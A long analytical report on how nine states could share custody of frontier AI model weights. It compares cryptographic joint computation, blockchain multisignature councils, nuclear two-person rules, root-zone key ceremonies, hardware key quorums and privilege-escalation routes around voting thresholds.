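An ordinary 70-billion-weight model takes tens of milliseconds per token. At SIGMA's projected speed for 405 billion weights, a 400-token answer (about 300 words) would take about 43 hours. That excludes preparation, which already requires 255 to 419 gigabytes of one-time keys per query at the published sizes. NEXUS is about thirty times faster per query if it processes 32 queries together.

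The rows are hard to compare because each system makes different assumptions. Das and colleagues found only one pair among the 62 systems with directly comparable results. But the overall slowdown, between a thousandfold and a hundred-thousandfold, is so large that these differences hardly matter for an escrow. The hundredfold estimate in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* relies on work from 2019 to 2023 and looks too optimistic for large language models.

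An escrow would probably have more overhead than the table suggests. Many of these systems hide a provider's weights from its customers, so one party may hold the weights in plaintext, whereas the nine states want nobody to hold them that way. Das and colleagues note that multiplying by weights adds more overhead when the weights are in shares. Also, 55 of the 62 systems assume that every party follows the protocol and at most inspects the data it receives. Protecting against states that might send false data would require stronger, slower methods.

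Few systems have close to nine participants. Zhang and colleagues write that most protocols for deep learning allow at most four. They ran their own protocol and an earlier one on eleven servers with simulated long-distance connections. VGG16, an image-recognition network that is tiny compared with current language models, took 10 to 13 minutes, including preparation. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that, even without network traffic, going from two parties to five raised the delay for small networks from under a second to several seconds.

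Cryptographic methods for running models are getting faster in some cases, but often without hiding the weights, which is what an escrow needs. Fan and colleagues needed 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with an 8-billion-weight model on one Nvidia H100 chip. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a similar task on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Both systems encrypt the prompt but leave the weights in plaintext. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) makes two-server computation 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA, but treats the weights as public by default. *Maverick* (2026) serves a 400-billion-weight model at 7 to 33 tokens per second when the client only checks the provider's arithmetic, and is slower when the prompt is hidden as well. Neither speed was measured with the weights hidden from the machine that runs them.

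For now, joint computation could suit a rare and important query to a small model, but it would not give nine governments a usable service from a frontier model. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that most tests stop at models the size of BERT, a language model from 2018.

### What a device or custodian adds

If the states want to require five votes for queries and seven for release, and want queries to run at normal speed, something other than the states themselves has to hold the complete key and count the votes. A machine with attested hardware could do this once seven states had checked its program and loaded the key into it.

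The members would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which vouches for the machine's identity, and whoever writes and updates its program. They would also have to trust the state that houses the machine not to break it open. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* warns that independent testing of such protections on AI chips has been scarce. If a human custodian were used instead, the members would have to trust that person rather than the chip. Either arrangement also leaves a complete key outside the members' shares, so three states could no longer destroy the model just by erasing their shares.

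| Rule the states want | What could enforce it | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Five votes to open a weaker model, seven for the full one | Separate keys | Nobody with fewer shares than each rule requires |
| Five votes to query a model, seven to release it | Attested hardware or a custodian | Anyone who breaks the hardware; the custodian |
| The same, for rare queries to a small model | Joint computation with an outside operator | The operator and five states |
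| Seven votes to release, five to destroy | A depositary with two backup shares | The depositary and five states |
| Five votes to re-key, seven to release | Hardware or a custodian that re-encrypts the weights | As for queries, plus the new shareholders if enough of them collude |

Hardware cannot make the nine-vote rule for admission effective, however, if seven states can obtain the plaintext weights. Those seven can give the weights to a tenth state or start a new escrow with it. A stricter admission rule could keep the tenth state out of the original institution, but it could not stop that state from getting the model.

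## How do multisignature wallets and blockchain councils vary thresholds by action?

People who own cryptocurrency together also need to count votes without trusting one official. They usually use a multisignature wallet, a small program that moves money only when enough of its listed members have signed. The program runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy and update by the same rules. If someone running one of those computers skipped the signature check, the others would reject the result.

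To pay a bill from a five-of-nine wallet, a member writes a message giving the recipient, the amount and a serial number. Five members sign it, each with a private key that stays on their own device. The wallet's program checks that the signatures come from five different members on its list and that the serial number is new, then pays.

The members never combine their keys, and their signatures authorise only the payment they signed, whereas a rebuilt key can be used for anything. The program reads the requested action before it counts the signatures, so it can require more signatures for some actions than for others.

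### Spending limits and falling thresholds

A fund might let two of its nine treasurers pay bills of up to $10,000 and require seven signatures for anything larger. Two dishonest treasurers could then split a million-dollar payment into a hundred small ones, so the wallet also has to limit how much two treasurers can spend per day. If the limit is $10,000 a day and the others take three days to notice and remove the pair, the fund loses about $30,000. Safe, a widely used wallet program on the Ethereum blockchain, has an add-on that lets the owners approve an allowance once, after which a named person can spend up to that amount in each period without more signatures.

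An allowance can also have an end date. A proposal on Tally, a voting site for blockchain organisations, would let Matter Labs, the company that develops the ZKsync network, create up to 20 million tokens, valued at $400,000, between 16 February and 31 December 2026. The tokens would reimburse rewards for people who had reported software bugs in ZKsync. Matter Labs would draw on the allowance through its multisignature wallet, and a separate council would check the claims.

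The nine states could treat queries like this. Seven of them would approve a monthly quota, and a smaller group would decide how to use it. A quota doesn't help with release, because releasing even one complete copy of the weights causes the entire loss.

Some wallets lower the threshold after a long period of inactivity, in case owners die or lose their keys. Bitcoin's scripts, the short programs that set conditions for spending coins, can check how long coins have gone unspent. A script could require seven of nine signatures at first, and five of nine if the coins have not moved for a year. Owners who still have seven keys can restart the one-year wait by paying the coins to themselves.

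In an escrow, the same rule would weaken the veto. Restarting the clock takes seven signatures, so five states that wanted a release could refuse to sign, wait out the year and release the weights on their own. A safer rule would let any one state restart the clock by showing that it was still active. Either rule would need a device to enforce it, since key shares work equally well at any date.

### Polygon's council

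Polygon and ZKsync are networks that process transactions more cheaply than Ethereum, and programs on Ethereum hold much of their users' money. Developers sometimes need to repair those programs, but anyone who can replace a program could install one that steals the money. Both networks have therefore given a council power over upgrades.

Bjelic and Rzeszowski, in *PIP-29*, proposed a thirteen-member council for Polygon. Seven members could make a change after a ten-day delay, which would give users time to withdraw their money. Ten members could make one immediately. Polygon (2023) described the thresholds as a balance between the risk of collusion and the need to reach enough signers in an emergency.

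At first, the type of change determined the route. Changing a contract's settings took seven signatures and a delay, while replacing its code took ten signatures and no delay, so seven members could not replace the code by waiting. Bjelic and Rzeszowski planned to open both routes to the same contracts later. *PIP-47*, by Gonzalez Juarez, Gonzalez de Chaves Garcia and colleagues, proposed a single program to handle both routes. Whoever submits a change marks whether it is an emergency. An emergency needs ten approvals. Anything else needs seven approvals, a ten-day wait and then seven confirmations, and approvals expire if the members do not finish in time.

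This design does not test whether an emergency exists, and members have used the fast route without one. Gupta's *Council Transparency Report* labels a change to validator rewards a "Regular change via the emergency track". That change had the ten signatures but did not give users the ten days.

Ten was chosen based on both the number of members an attacker would have to win over and their share of the council, 77 per cent. Any four members can therefore block the fast route, while blocking the slow one takes seven. One commenter on the original proposal suggested allowing at most three members from any one country, so that a crackdown there would still leave ten.

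A council member can itself be a group with its own threshold. In February, *2026 Polygon Protocol Council Membership Update* (von Hessert, 2026) proposed a membership list that gave two seats to Polygon Labs, the company behind the network, and left the council's signature rules unchanged. L2BEAT, which monitors such networks and has a seat on the council itself, reports in *Polygon PoS* that one of Polygon Labs' seats belongs to a wallet that needs only two of its seven signers. A state's vote in an escrow would have the same weakness if two officials could cast it.

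The larger problem is that the council does not control all of Polygon's contracts. In December 2024, *PIP-54* (Rzeszowski, Tomar and Rook, 2024) proposed giving it the contracts for Polygon's main network, which an older five-of-nine wallet controlled. L2BEAT's October 2026 entries show that five of those nine signers can still upgrade the core contracts with no delay. The network secures about $3.8 billion. The council's thresholds of seven and ten do not apply to those contracts.

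### ZKsync's council

ZKsync varies its thresholds more finely. Its Security Council has eight members, all organisations. The current figures come from ZKsync Association's *Schedule 3* and match those in L2BEAT's *ZKsync Era*. The earlier figures applied to a twelve-member council, which the ZKsync Security Council (2026) proposed shrinking in a vote that closed on 30 April.

| Action | Approvals now | Approvals before | Timing |
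|---|---|---|---|
| Approve an upgrade that token holders have passed | 4 of 8 | 6 of 12 | Takes effect a day later |
| Soft freeze | 3 of 8 | 3 of 12 | Lasts 12 hours |
| Hard freeze | 6 of 8 | 9 of 12 | Lasts 7 days |
| Unfreeze early | 6 of 8 | 9 of 12 | Immediate |
| Emergency upgrade | 6 of 8, plus 5 of 8 Guardians and 3 of 6 Foundation signers | 9 of 12, plus the same 5 and 3 | Immediate |

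A freeze stops withdrawals and the settlement of transactions on Ethereum. Three Council members can start a short freeze, but ending it early takes six. The short freeze gives the Council time to find the three more members needed for a long freeze, since members are expected to respond within six hours. Six members can also change the threshold for a short freeze to any number from one to six, so they could let a single member pause the network.

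An ordinary upgrade needs approval from only half the Council because token holders have already voted on it. Votes representing at least 630 million tokens, 3 per cent of the maximum supply, must be cast, and a majority must be in favour. The Council then checks the upgrade for technical faults. An emergency upgrade skips the token vote, so it needs more Council signatures and the consent of two other bodies.

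When the Council shrank, it kept most thresholds at the same percentage, but this did not preserve the same protection. An attacker seeking its approval for an emergency upgrade now has to win over six members instead of nine. Three members can now block an emergency upgrade by refusing, where it used to take four. The soft freeze threshold stayed at three members because the Council wanted a minimum number involved whatever its size.

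The written rules are partly out of date. ZKsync Association's *Schedule 2* still requires nine Council signatures for a hard freeze or an emergency upgrade, more than the Council has members. Under ZKsync Association's *ZKsync Governance Procedures* (2024), the code prevails when it conflicts with the written rules. An escrow's treaty and the program in its device could also come to conflict, and the device would follow the program.

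### Delay in place of signatures

Polygon's design requires three fewer signatures if an action waits ten days. ZKsync similarly allows an upgrade to proceed without Council approval if it waits longer and the Guardians approve it. Once token holders have passed an upgrade and a three-day veto period has ended, four Council members can approve it, which starts a final one-day wait. If the Council does not approve it, five Guardians can, but only after 30 days. L2BEAT puts the shortest time from proposal to upgrade at about 14 days through the Council and 44 through the Guardians.

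A delay before an approved action takes effect helps only if someone can act during it. Polygon's users can withdraw their money before a change they distrust takes effect. ZKsync's users have about four days to do so after an ordinary vote closes, although L2BEAT warns that the network's operator can block withdrawals without notice. Members of an escrow can't protect themselves by leaving, because a state that leaves before a release is still affected by the released model. For them, a delay is useful only if someone can cancel the release or if members may change their votes.

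Suppose five of the nine states could approve a release, wait ten days and then confirm it with five votes, instead of needing seven votes at once. Under the illustrative error rates used earlier, a single five-vote approval would let through bad releases about 300 times as often as a seven-vote approval. To match the seven-vote rule, the states would have to reject all but about one in 300 of those bad requests at the second vote. New evidence might turn up in ten days, but governments relying on the same faulty intelligence will probably repeat their mistake.

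In return, the two votes would block only 2 to 4 per cent of justified releases, compared with 26 per cent under the seven-vote rule. That would be a good trade for many decisions, but not for a release, because a mistaken release is permanent. It makes more sense to add a delay to the seven votes than to replace two of them with a delay.

Waiting can also be dangerous, because an upgrade that repairs a security flaw reveals the flaw to anyone who reads it, and a public delay gives attackers time to exploit it. In its proposal *Update Emergency Upgrade Terminology and Classification* (2026), the ZKsync Security Council adds that AI-assisted research is speeding up the discovery of such flaws. An escrow that announced a re-keying ten days ahead would similarly warn a thief.

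Deciding how long a delay should be is harder than deciding whether to have one. ZKsync cut its separate delay on withdrawals from 21 hours to three in January 2025, then raised it to 24 hours in October 2026.

### Approval by a second body

An emergency upgrade on ZKsync takes fourteen signatures out of a possible 22, and they must come from six Council members, five Guardians and three Foundation signers. An attacker therefore has to win over enough people in each group. If any fourteen signatures were enough, the attacker could pick the fourteen people easiest to bribe or deceive and leave one group out almost entirely.

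Requiring approval from separate groups also makes actions easier to block. Blocking an action under a 14-of-22 rule would take nine people, but three Council members, four Guardians or four Foundation signers can block an emergency upgrade. The requirement therefore suits actions such as releasing weights, where a wrongful approval is much worse than a wrongful refusal.

Some evidence suggests that a second check finds real problems. Between August 2024 and September 2025, the ZKsync Security Council (2025) reviewed thirteen upgrades that had come through the ordinary process and withheld approval from two after finding faults. The developers resubmitted both, and the Council approved the new versions. The Council usually approved an upgrade in less than 36 hours, so the check added little delay.

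How much protection a second body adds depends on how independent it is of the first. Matter Labs has a seat on the Council, and its co-founder Alex Gluchowski is one of the eight Guardians named in ZKsync Association's *Schedule 4*. The Guardians can also veto proposals about their own membership, so token holders have no certain way to remove them.

Five Guardians can veto an upgrade by sending the Council a signed statement during the three-day veto period. The rules then require the Council to withhold its approval, but the contract that carries out upgrades does not enforce the veto. It would still accept signatures from four Council members, and L2BEAT notes that nobody can cancel a proposal in the contract.

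Cryptography could enforce a rule that a second body must consent to any release from escrow. The states could add a second layer of encryption under a key that any three of five inspectors can rebuild. Seven states would then need three inspectors to release the weights, but three inspectors could make the weights unreadable by erasing their shares. A delay is harder to enforce, because it needs a trusted device with a reliable clock.

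### Narrow and expiring powers

A council can safely let a few members use an emergency power if that power can do only limited harm. ENS, which runs a naming system for Ethereum addresses, has an eight-member council whose only power is to cancel malicious proposals, and four members are enough to use it. They cannot propose anything, spend money or change a contract, so the worst they can do is stop a good proposal.

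The ENS power also expires after two years. After the deadline and a short buffer, anyone can trigger the code that removes it. In *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, avsa.eth proposed a new version that would let token holders vote to extend the term but would not let the council extend its own. Token holders rejected that proposal, but ENS (2026) reported in July that they had approved a new council for another two years.

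Lido's *Emergency Brakes* describes an even narrower power at the service, which pools cryptocurrency and earns interest on it. Three of six committee members could pause withdrawals once, for eleven days, and this power was due to lapse on 1 March 2026. Similarly, after ZKsync's Council has used both a soft and a hard freeze, it cannot freeze the network again until all three bodies have passed an emergency upgrade. Anyone can lift a freeze once it runs out.

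An expiry date could also stop three states from maintaining a hospital's inference access against the wishes of the other six. If the permission lapses every six months unless members renew it, the states that want to keep it have to gather enough votes.

ZKsync's three bodies can use an emergency upgrade to replace almost any part of the system, including the contract that enforces the upgrade rules, and they have begun to use such upgrades more often. The Security Council's first report covers fourteen months and lists three emergency upgrades, one of them a planned test. ZKsync Security Council's *Notice of 2026 Instant Upgrades* (2026) lists five between January and August 2026. All five were preventive repairs of flaws that showed no sign of being exploited. The reasons for secrecy were sound, but token holders did not vote on any of the five. States that set up a fast route for rare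 crises should expect to use it for ordinary business too.

### Where the comparison with weights fails

A council that approves a faulty upgrade can often freeze the network and install a corrected version. It can sometimes recover stolen tokens too. In April 2025 someone used a compromised administrator account to create about 112 million ZKsync tokens, worth around $5 million. The Security Council offered the thief a safe way to return them and recovered the full amount. The ledger showed that the thief no longer had the tokens, but nobody could prove that a thief who returned stolen AI weights had kept no copy.

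A blockchain is also a poor place to keep a decryption key, because every computer that runs a contract has to read the contract's data. The nine states could record their votes on a blockchain and let anyone check that seven had approved a release, but a custodian or device off the blockchain would still have to hold the key and act on the result.

The members are also very different. ZKsync's Council members are companies that sign contracts, earn $3,000 a month and agree to answer within hours. A government might need a cabinet meeting or a vote in parliament to approve a release, and no employer or court could make it respond sooner. Token holders can also replace Council members for poor performance or other reasons. In April 2026 they removed all four individual members of ZKsync's Council, partly because Matter Labs had heard that banks would rather deal with organisations. The proposal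 did not criticise any of the four members' work. A state seems very unlikely to join an escrow on those terms.

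## How do two-person rules and hardware key vaults divide their powers?

Blockchain councils can rely on many independent computers to check the number of signatures. Missile crews and the custodians of important cryptographic keys have no public ledger, so they use locks, sealed devices and people who watch each other. They care about who takes part in each action as well as how many people do.

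### The two aims of a two-person rule

A two-person rule keeps anyone from being alone with something dangerous. Under the US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)*, no one may have unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset while alone.

A two-person rule is meant to stop deliberate harm, since a saboteur would need an accomplice, and to catch honest mistakes. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) covers both with the phrase "incorrect act or unauthorized procedure".

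To catch mistakes, the second person has to understand the task, so the Air Force requires each team member to be able to spot a wrong step promptly. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team. An unqualified visitor doesn't count as a second person and needs two qualified escorts.

Suppose one technician in a thousand would sabotage a weapon, and technicians make a serious mistake in one task in a thousand. If supervisors pair technicians at random, about one pair in a million will consist of two saboteurs. But if the second technician notices half of the first one's mistakes, the rate of serious mistakes falls only to one in two thousand. In an escrow, a state whose officials cannot read a program before approving it could still refuse to join a plot, but it would catch few errors.

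The U.S. Air Force treats it as a violation if someone alone had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, whether or not they touched it. This makes the rule easier to enforce, because finding out whether someone was alone is easier than finding out what they did. The Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) aimed to ensure that a lone individual could not perform a forbidden act. The 2020 version aims only to minimise and detect opportunities for such acts.

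### Launching a Minuteman missile

The Minuteman III is the United States' land-based nuclear missile. Only the president can order its use, according to the Department of Defense. A two-person crew in a launch control centre receives the order as a coded message and must authenticate it.

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the next steps at Delta One, a launch centre that is now part of a historic site. The officers unlocked a small red safe, and each took a key and put it into their console. They had to turn the keys at the same time, and the switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both.

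Launching a missile takes an enabling code and two votes from separate crews, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article. A crew first enables the missile with the code, a step one officer compares to cocking a pistol. The crew members then turn their keys together, which sends the missile one launch vote. The second vote can come from another launch centre or an airborne command post.

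Launching from two ground centres therefore takes four officers, who must make up two complete crews. One officer from each of four crews could not send a single vote. This requirement protects against a danger that a simple four-person threshold would not. Two officers who spend long shifts together might talk each other into voting to launch, or an intruder might take both hostage, but neither event would produce a vote from the other centre.

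Older U.S. Air Force missile safety rules also barred any individual or courier team from having all the codes needed for a launch at the same time.

The Air Force worries about wrongly blocking a launch as well as wrongly approving one. It calls the ability to launch on the president's order "positive control", and the ability to prevent any other launch "nuclear surety". One crew's refusal need not stop a launch, because other crews can supply the votes and override a crew that tries to inhibit the launch. Wiese says the screening programme for missile staff looks for people who might launch without an order or might not turn their keys when ordered to. In a launch vote, officers confirm that a genuine order has arrived, not that the launch is a good idea.

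### The key to the internet's root zone

The root zone is the internet's top-level directory, which computers use to find domains such as .com and .org. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has altered the directory's answers. The chain of signatures starts with one private key, the root zone key signing key.

Public Technical Identifiers' *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the rules for this key. Public Technical Identifiers operates the key under contract to ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names. It keeps the key in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can sign with a key without revealing it.

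Activating a device for routine signing requires three of seven Crypto Officers. The officers come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with Public Technical Identifiers, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. They insert their credentials one at a time, and enough of them must stay in the room while the device is active. The policy document gives the PIN for all the smartcards, 11223344, so the protection comes from controlling the cards. The cards stay in safe deposit boxes inside the secure facility, and the officers hold the keys.

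A separate group, the Recovery Key Share Holders, can restore the signing key if both devices at a site lose it. Staff keep encrypted backups of the signing key in sealed bags, in the same safe as the devices. The key that decrypts those backups is split into seven shares, and any five holders can combine their shares to rebuild it.

The five-of-seven rule works like the nine states' split key, because four shares are not enough to rebuild anything. The three-of-seven rule is an approval rule, because the device already contains a usable signing key and uses it only after three officers approve.

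Public Technical Identifiers does not explain why it chose different numbers, but the two jobs carry different risks. In the table, each holder has an assumed, independent 20 per cent chance of being unavailable.

| Job | Holders needed | Absences that block it | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a device for signing | 3 of 7 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Recover the backup key | 5 of 7 | 3 | 15% |

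Signing has to happen on schedule because each signature is valid for at most 21 days, and the operator normally cannot make signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. If the officers kept failing to meet, the signatures would expire and computers that check them would start rejecting the directory's answers. Recovery is rarely needed and can usually wait, because there are spare devices and more than one facility.

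Misusing the recovery shares could also do more lasting damage than misusing the power to sign. Three dishonest officers might get the device to sign something false, but the signing key would stay inside it. Anyone with five shares and a stolen backup might be able to rebuild the key elsewhere and use it unsupervised. In an escrow of AI weights, signing resembles inference, where answers leave the machine but the weights stay. Recovery is closer to releasing the weights.

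Using different people for different actions adds protection beyond the approval thresholds. A thief who corrupts the officers at routine ceremonies gets no recovery shares. Corrupting five share holders isn't enough either, because the encrypted backups are in a safe that the operator's staff control.

The share holders may go years without being needed, so each must prove every year that they still have their share. The operator also needs written procedures for the permanent loss of two to four shares, and for the loss of more than four.

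ICANN reports that the COVID-19 pandemic temporarily forced remote-only attendance at signing ceremonies. In April 2020, Public Technical Identifiers updated its policy to cover making extra signatures further in advance. In November it added rules on how to store them and what level of management must approve. Both organisations that operate the root zone's keys must consent, as must their executives. Signing in advance can get them through an emergency without lowering the threshold. The nine states could likewise approve several months of hospital queries before an expected disruption, though stockpiling approvals for a release would defeat the purpose of voting on it.

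When a new signing key replaces an old one, the operator retains the old key for 30 days but may not sign with it. The old key then expires, and staff must destroy it at each site's next ceremony so that no one can reconstruct it from what remains. The operator may not archive a copy.

Under a schedule presented at DNS-OARC, a forum for domain-name operators, the replacement key would start signing on 11 October 2026 and the old key would be revoked on 11 January 2027. Revocation signals computers to stop trusting the old key, so a secretly kept copy would be of little use. Encrypted weights have no equivalent, since an old key still opens any copy of the file that was encrypted with it.

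### One set of cards with several thresholds

The root zone uses separate groups for separate jobs. Entrust's nShield hardware security modules can also give one group several thresholds. The company's *Security Worlds* describes a system in which one or more devices share a master key. A set of administrator cards controls recovery, replacement and the addition of devices, while separate sets of operator cards control everyday use of keys. No card can belong to two sets.

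In nShield, the administrator card set protects several keys for different operations, and each operation can require a different number of cards. An administrator can therefore use one card for decisions with different thresholds. Two split keys to the same weights could not enforce different thresholds for different operations, but nShield can because its cards authorise operations inside a device that does not release the protected keys.

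The person who creates the system chooses a main quorum and can set a lower one for individual functions. Entrust's *Creating and managing a Security World* gives this example:

| Function | Administrator cards needed |
|---|---|
| Replace a set of operator cards | The main quorum |
| Allocate permanent memory in the device | 2 |
| Set the device's clock | 1 |
| Add another device | 1 |
| Replace a forgotten passphrase | Switched off |

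These settings show that graded thresholds are an ordinary commercial feature, but the example is not a good model for an escrow. Adding a device copies the master key into it, which is a much bigger step than setting a clock. Setting the clock would also matter if a program in the device used it to enforce a waiting period before a release.

Entrust recommends requiring more than half the cards, so that two separate groups cannot each form a quorum. It advises against requiring all of them, because losing one card would then make the set impossible to replace. These are only recommendations, and an administrator who doesn't choose a quorum gets a single-card set in the default mode, so the nine states would need to check the settings as well as the brand of device.

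Entrust fixes the security options for its nShield modules when the system is created so that nobody can weaken them later. If an administrator loses a card, the others can issue a replacement set, but it must have the same total number of cards and the same main quorum. Amazon's CloudHSM lets administrators change quorums after setup.

Administrators with enough cards for both an old system and a new one can get around the fixed quorums by moving keys to the new system, which can have different quorums. This works only for keys marked as recoverable, which is the default. Fixed settings stop one cardholder from lowering a threshold on the existing system, but a full quorum can still move the keys to a system with weaker rules. For the nine states, this would matter most if the quorum for moving keys were lower than the quorum for release.

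Old administrator cards pose a similar problem to old key shares. Entrust warns that a replaced card set still works with old backup data, and recommends erasing the old cards. It also says that the system can control who uses a key but cannot prevent an authorised user from using it fraudulently.

### Access to weights inside laboratories

AI laboratories face a smaller version of the escrow problem, because their engineers need to work with weights that no single engineer should be able to take. The research organisation RAND (2024) proposed five levels of security for weights. Its third level, which is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and malicious insiders, gives fewer people access as the possible damage grows:

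| Type of access | Who may have it |
|---|---|
| Query the model through a service | The public, indirectly |
| Run any code on the weights, with tightly limited output | At most 100 people |
| Work directly with the weights on an isolated network | At most 50 people |
| Copy the weights | At most 20 people |

Every full copy also needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. They approve a fixed number of copies in advance. Changes to sensitive code need two approvals, and RAND stresses that programmers must not be able to skip this check, for example with a button that forces a change through.

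Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests that tighter software interfaces can ease the conflict, because a researcher can often do useful work without being able to read the whole weights file.

Under the procedure Anthropic described in a May 2025 security report, an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second party's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An intruder who steals one employee's account therefore still needs someone else's approval and cannot rely on a permission granted months ago.

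This gives only limited reassurance about insiders. Anthropic's security standard at the time covered basic insiders, who had no access to the systems that process weights. It excluded insiders who had such access or could request it, as well as insiders working for a foreign state. Those excluded insiders are the best placed to misuse a two-party procedure, and an escrow between rival governments would have to treat them as a central threat.

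The two approvers inside a company also work for the same employer, and a government can give that employer orders, as the US government did to Anthropic in June 2026. An internal two-party rule isn't designed to prevent that.

### What states could copy

The nine states could separate the officials who handle everyday queries from those who hold the release shares. A science ministry might approve inference requests online while another office keeps the state's release share in an offline vault. Hackers who broke into the ministry could then approve queries but not get the share. This wouldn't restrain the government itself, which could give orders to both offices.

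Each state could also require two officials to cast its vote, as a missile crew does. But this could make justified requests much harder to approve. Suppose the 20 per cent failure rate used earlier comes entirely from one official being absent or mistaken:

| Officials needed for a state's vote | Chance that one state fails to approve | Justified requests blocked under the seven-vote rule |
|---|---|---|
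| 1 of 1 | 20% | 26% |
| 2 of 2 | 36% | 69% |
| 2 of 3 | 10% | 6% |

Letting any two of three officials cast a state's vote also reduces the chance that the state wrongly approves a bad request, from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. This seems an easy improvement, although it helps only with individual officials' errors. If a cabinet decides to refuse or approve a request, all three officials will presumably follow that decision.

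A yearly ceremony could reveal lost shares before a third loss made the key unrecoverable, though it could not show whether a state had given someone else a copy of its share. The states could also rehearse a release with a harmless file, in front of witnesses from every member, to check that the devices work and the right officials turn up. Missile crews practise in simulators every month. The U.S. Air Force does not accept a war exercise as an emergency that justifies breaking the two-person rule, and an escrow would likewise need to follow its approval rules during rehearsals.

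The thresholds themselves are harder to apply to an escrow. Missile crews serve one chain of command and confirm a decision the president has already made. Laboratory employees work for one company. The Crypto Officers are more independent, but they help with a scheduled task that nobody disputes, and the operator's committee approves changes to the policy. Members of an escrow would decide whether an action should happen at all, and they would often disagree. The three-officer threshold for activating a signing device is therefore weak evidence for how many governments should approve a query.

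RAND's approach of limiting who is eligible would also be hard to apply among states. An engineer who loses permission to copy weights can still do most of their job, but a government excluded from the vote on release would lose much of its reason for joining.

The Air Force's rules for bases in allied countries come closest to custody shared between states. Foreign nationals can serve on a two-person team if their government screens them under an equivalent reliability programme. But when a host-nation pilot alone vouches for entry to the secure area, a US custodian must also be there, so that the United States keeps custody until an authorised release. Nine equal states would have no such custodian, and each would have to decide whether to trust how the others screen their officials.

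## How does an easily approved action become a back door to a harder one?

A high threshold protects an action only if there is no easier way to get the same result. Suppose a clerk isn't allowed to open the payroll file but can reset the password of a manager who is. After resetting it, the clerk can log in as the manager and read the file. Security researchers call it privilege escalation when someone uses the rights they have to gain rights that nobody gave them.

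An escrow with several thresholds has the same weakness. Any vote that changes the rules, the device or the list of voters could, like the clerk's password reset, let people get around a higher threshold.

### Finding the effective threshold

The effective threshold of an action is the smallest number of members who can bring it about by any route. To find it, the states can list every action and draw an arrow from action A to action B whenever doing A lets the same group do B. A route is a chain of arrows ending at the action they want to protect. Its cost is the highest threshold along it, counting each threshold as it stands when the group reaches that step. The effective threshold is the cost of the cheapest route:

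E(release) = min over all routes of (max over the route's steps of the threshold at that step).

The formula uses the highest threshold rather than the sum because the same members can vote at every step. Suppose three states can appoint the engineer who writes updates for the escrow's device, six must approve each update, and an updated device could release the weights without a vote. The same six states can approve every step, so the route requires only six states. Adding the thresholds would be correct only if separate bodies had to agree, such as six states and three inspectors.

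Suppose nine states have one vote each, and releasing the weights takes seven votes but changing any threshold takes only four. Four states can then lower the release threshold to four and release the weights, even if the other five vote against both steps.

| Action | Stated threshold | Effective threshold | Effective threshold if changes take 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Inference access | 5 | 4 | 5 |
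| Changing a threshold | 4 | 4 | 7 |

With the illustrative error rates used earlier, this makes a wrongful release nearly 2,800 times as likely as under a true seven-vote rule. Requiring seven votes for changes closes the route. Requiring nine would add no further protection against wrongful release, because seven states could still release the weights directly.

A longer list of actions is easier to check one group size at a time. For a group of four, the analyst assumes that four states act together and take every step that helps them, sees what else becomes possible, and repeats this until nothing new appears. If the four can reach a release, its effective threshold is four or lower. With nine members, this method takes at most nine tests. It also covers actions that depend on two earlier steps, which a simple chain of arrows can miss.

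### When the search can fail

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a computer system as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something it might use, and each cell lists the row's rights over the column. A command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or removes rows and columns. A system is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that lacked it. The paper proves that no single method can determine, for every system, whether it is safe in this sense.

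The proof uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program. Each row stands for one square of the machine's memory tape, and the rights record what is written there and where the machine is reading. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another row. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. A method that could always predict whether that right will appear could also predict whether any program will finish, which no algorithm can do.

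The proof depends on commands being able to create new rows without limit. Harrison and colleagues show that if commands cannot create anything, an algorithm can always decide safety, although it may be too slow for a large system. *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, describes a more restricted system, also from 1976, in which the time needed to decide safety grows only in proportion to the system's size.

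The nine-state escrow has few enough possible settings for a laptop to check them all quickly. The original five actions plus changing thresholds make six, and if each can require from one to nine votes, there are 9⁶ = 531,441 settings. Checking them all works only while the lists of actions and members stay limited, so the states should cap the membership. Software updates are harder to limit because a new program can add actions that nobody has listed, so it is safest to draw an arrow from updating the software to every other action.

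Harrison and colleagues also advise removing trusted people from the table before testing it, because every system looks unsafe if an owner can give a right away. The states could test their escrow twice, treating the custodian as honest and then as an accomplice, to see how much depends on that one person. But the test can only find routes that use the listed actions, and in practice an action left off the list by mistake is probably a bigger danger than undecidability.

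### The Drift theft

Drift is a cryptocurrency exchange on the Solana blockchain. Any two members of its five-member Security Council could together use the exchange's administrator powers. On 1 April 2026 a thief used two members' approvals to take over the exchange, then removed most of its money in about twelve minutes.

BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) explains that two members signed misleading requests that transferred administrator control, so the attackers did not need the members' keys. According to Cyfrin, the attackers had met Drift contributors in person and spent six months building trust. The members kept their keys on separate hardware devices, but this did not help because they could not tell what they were signing.

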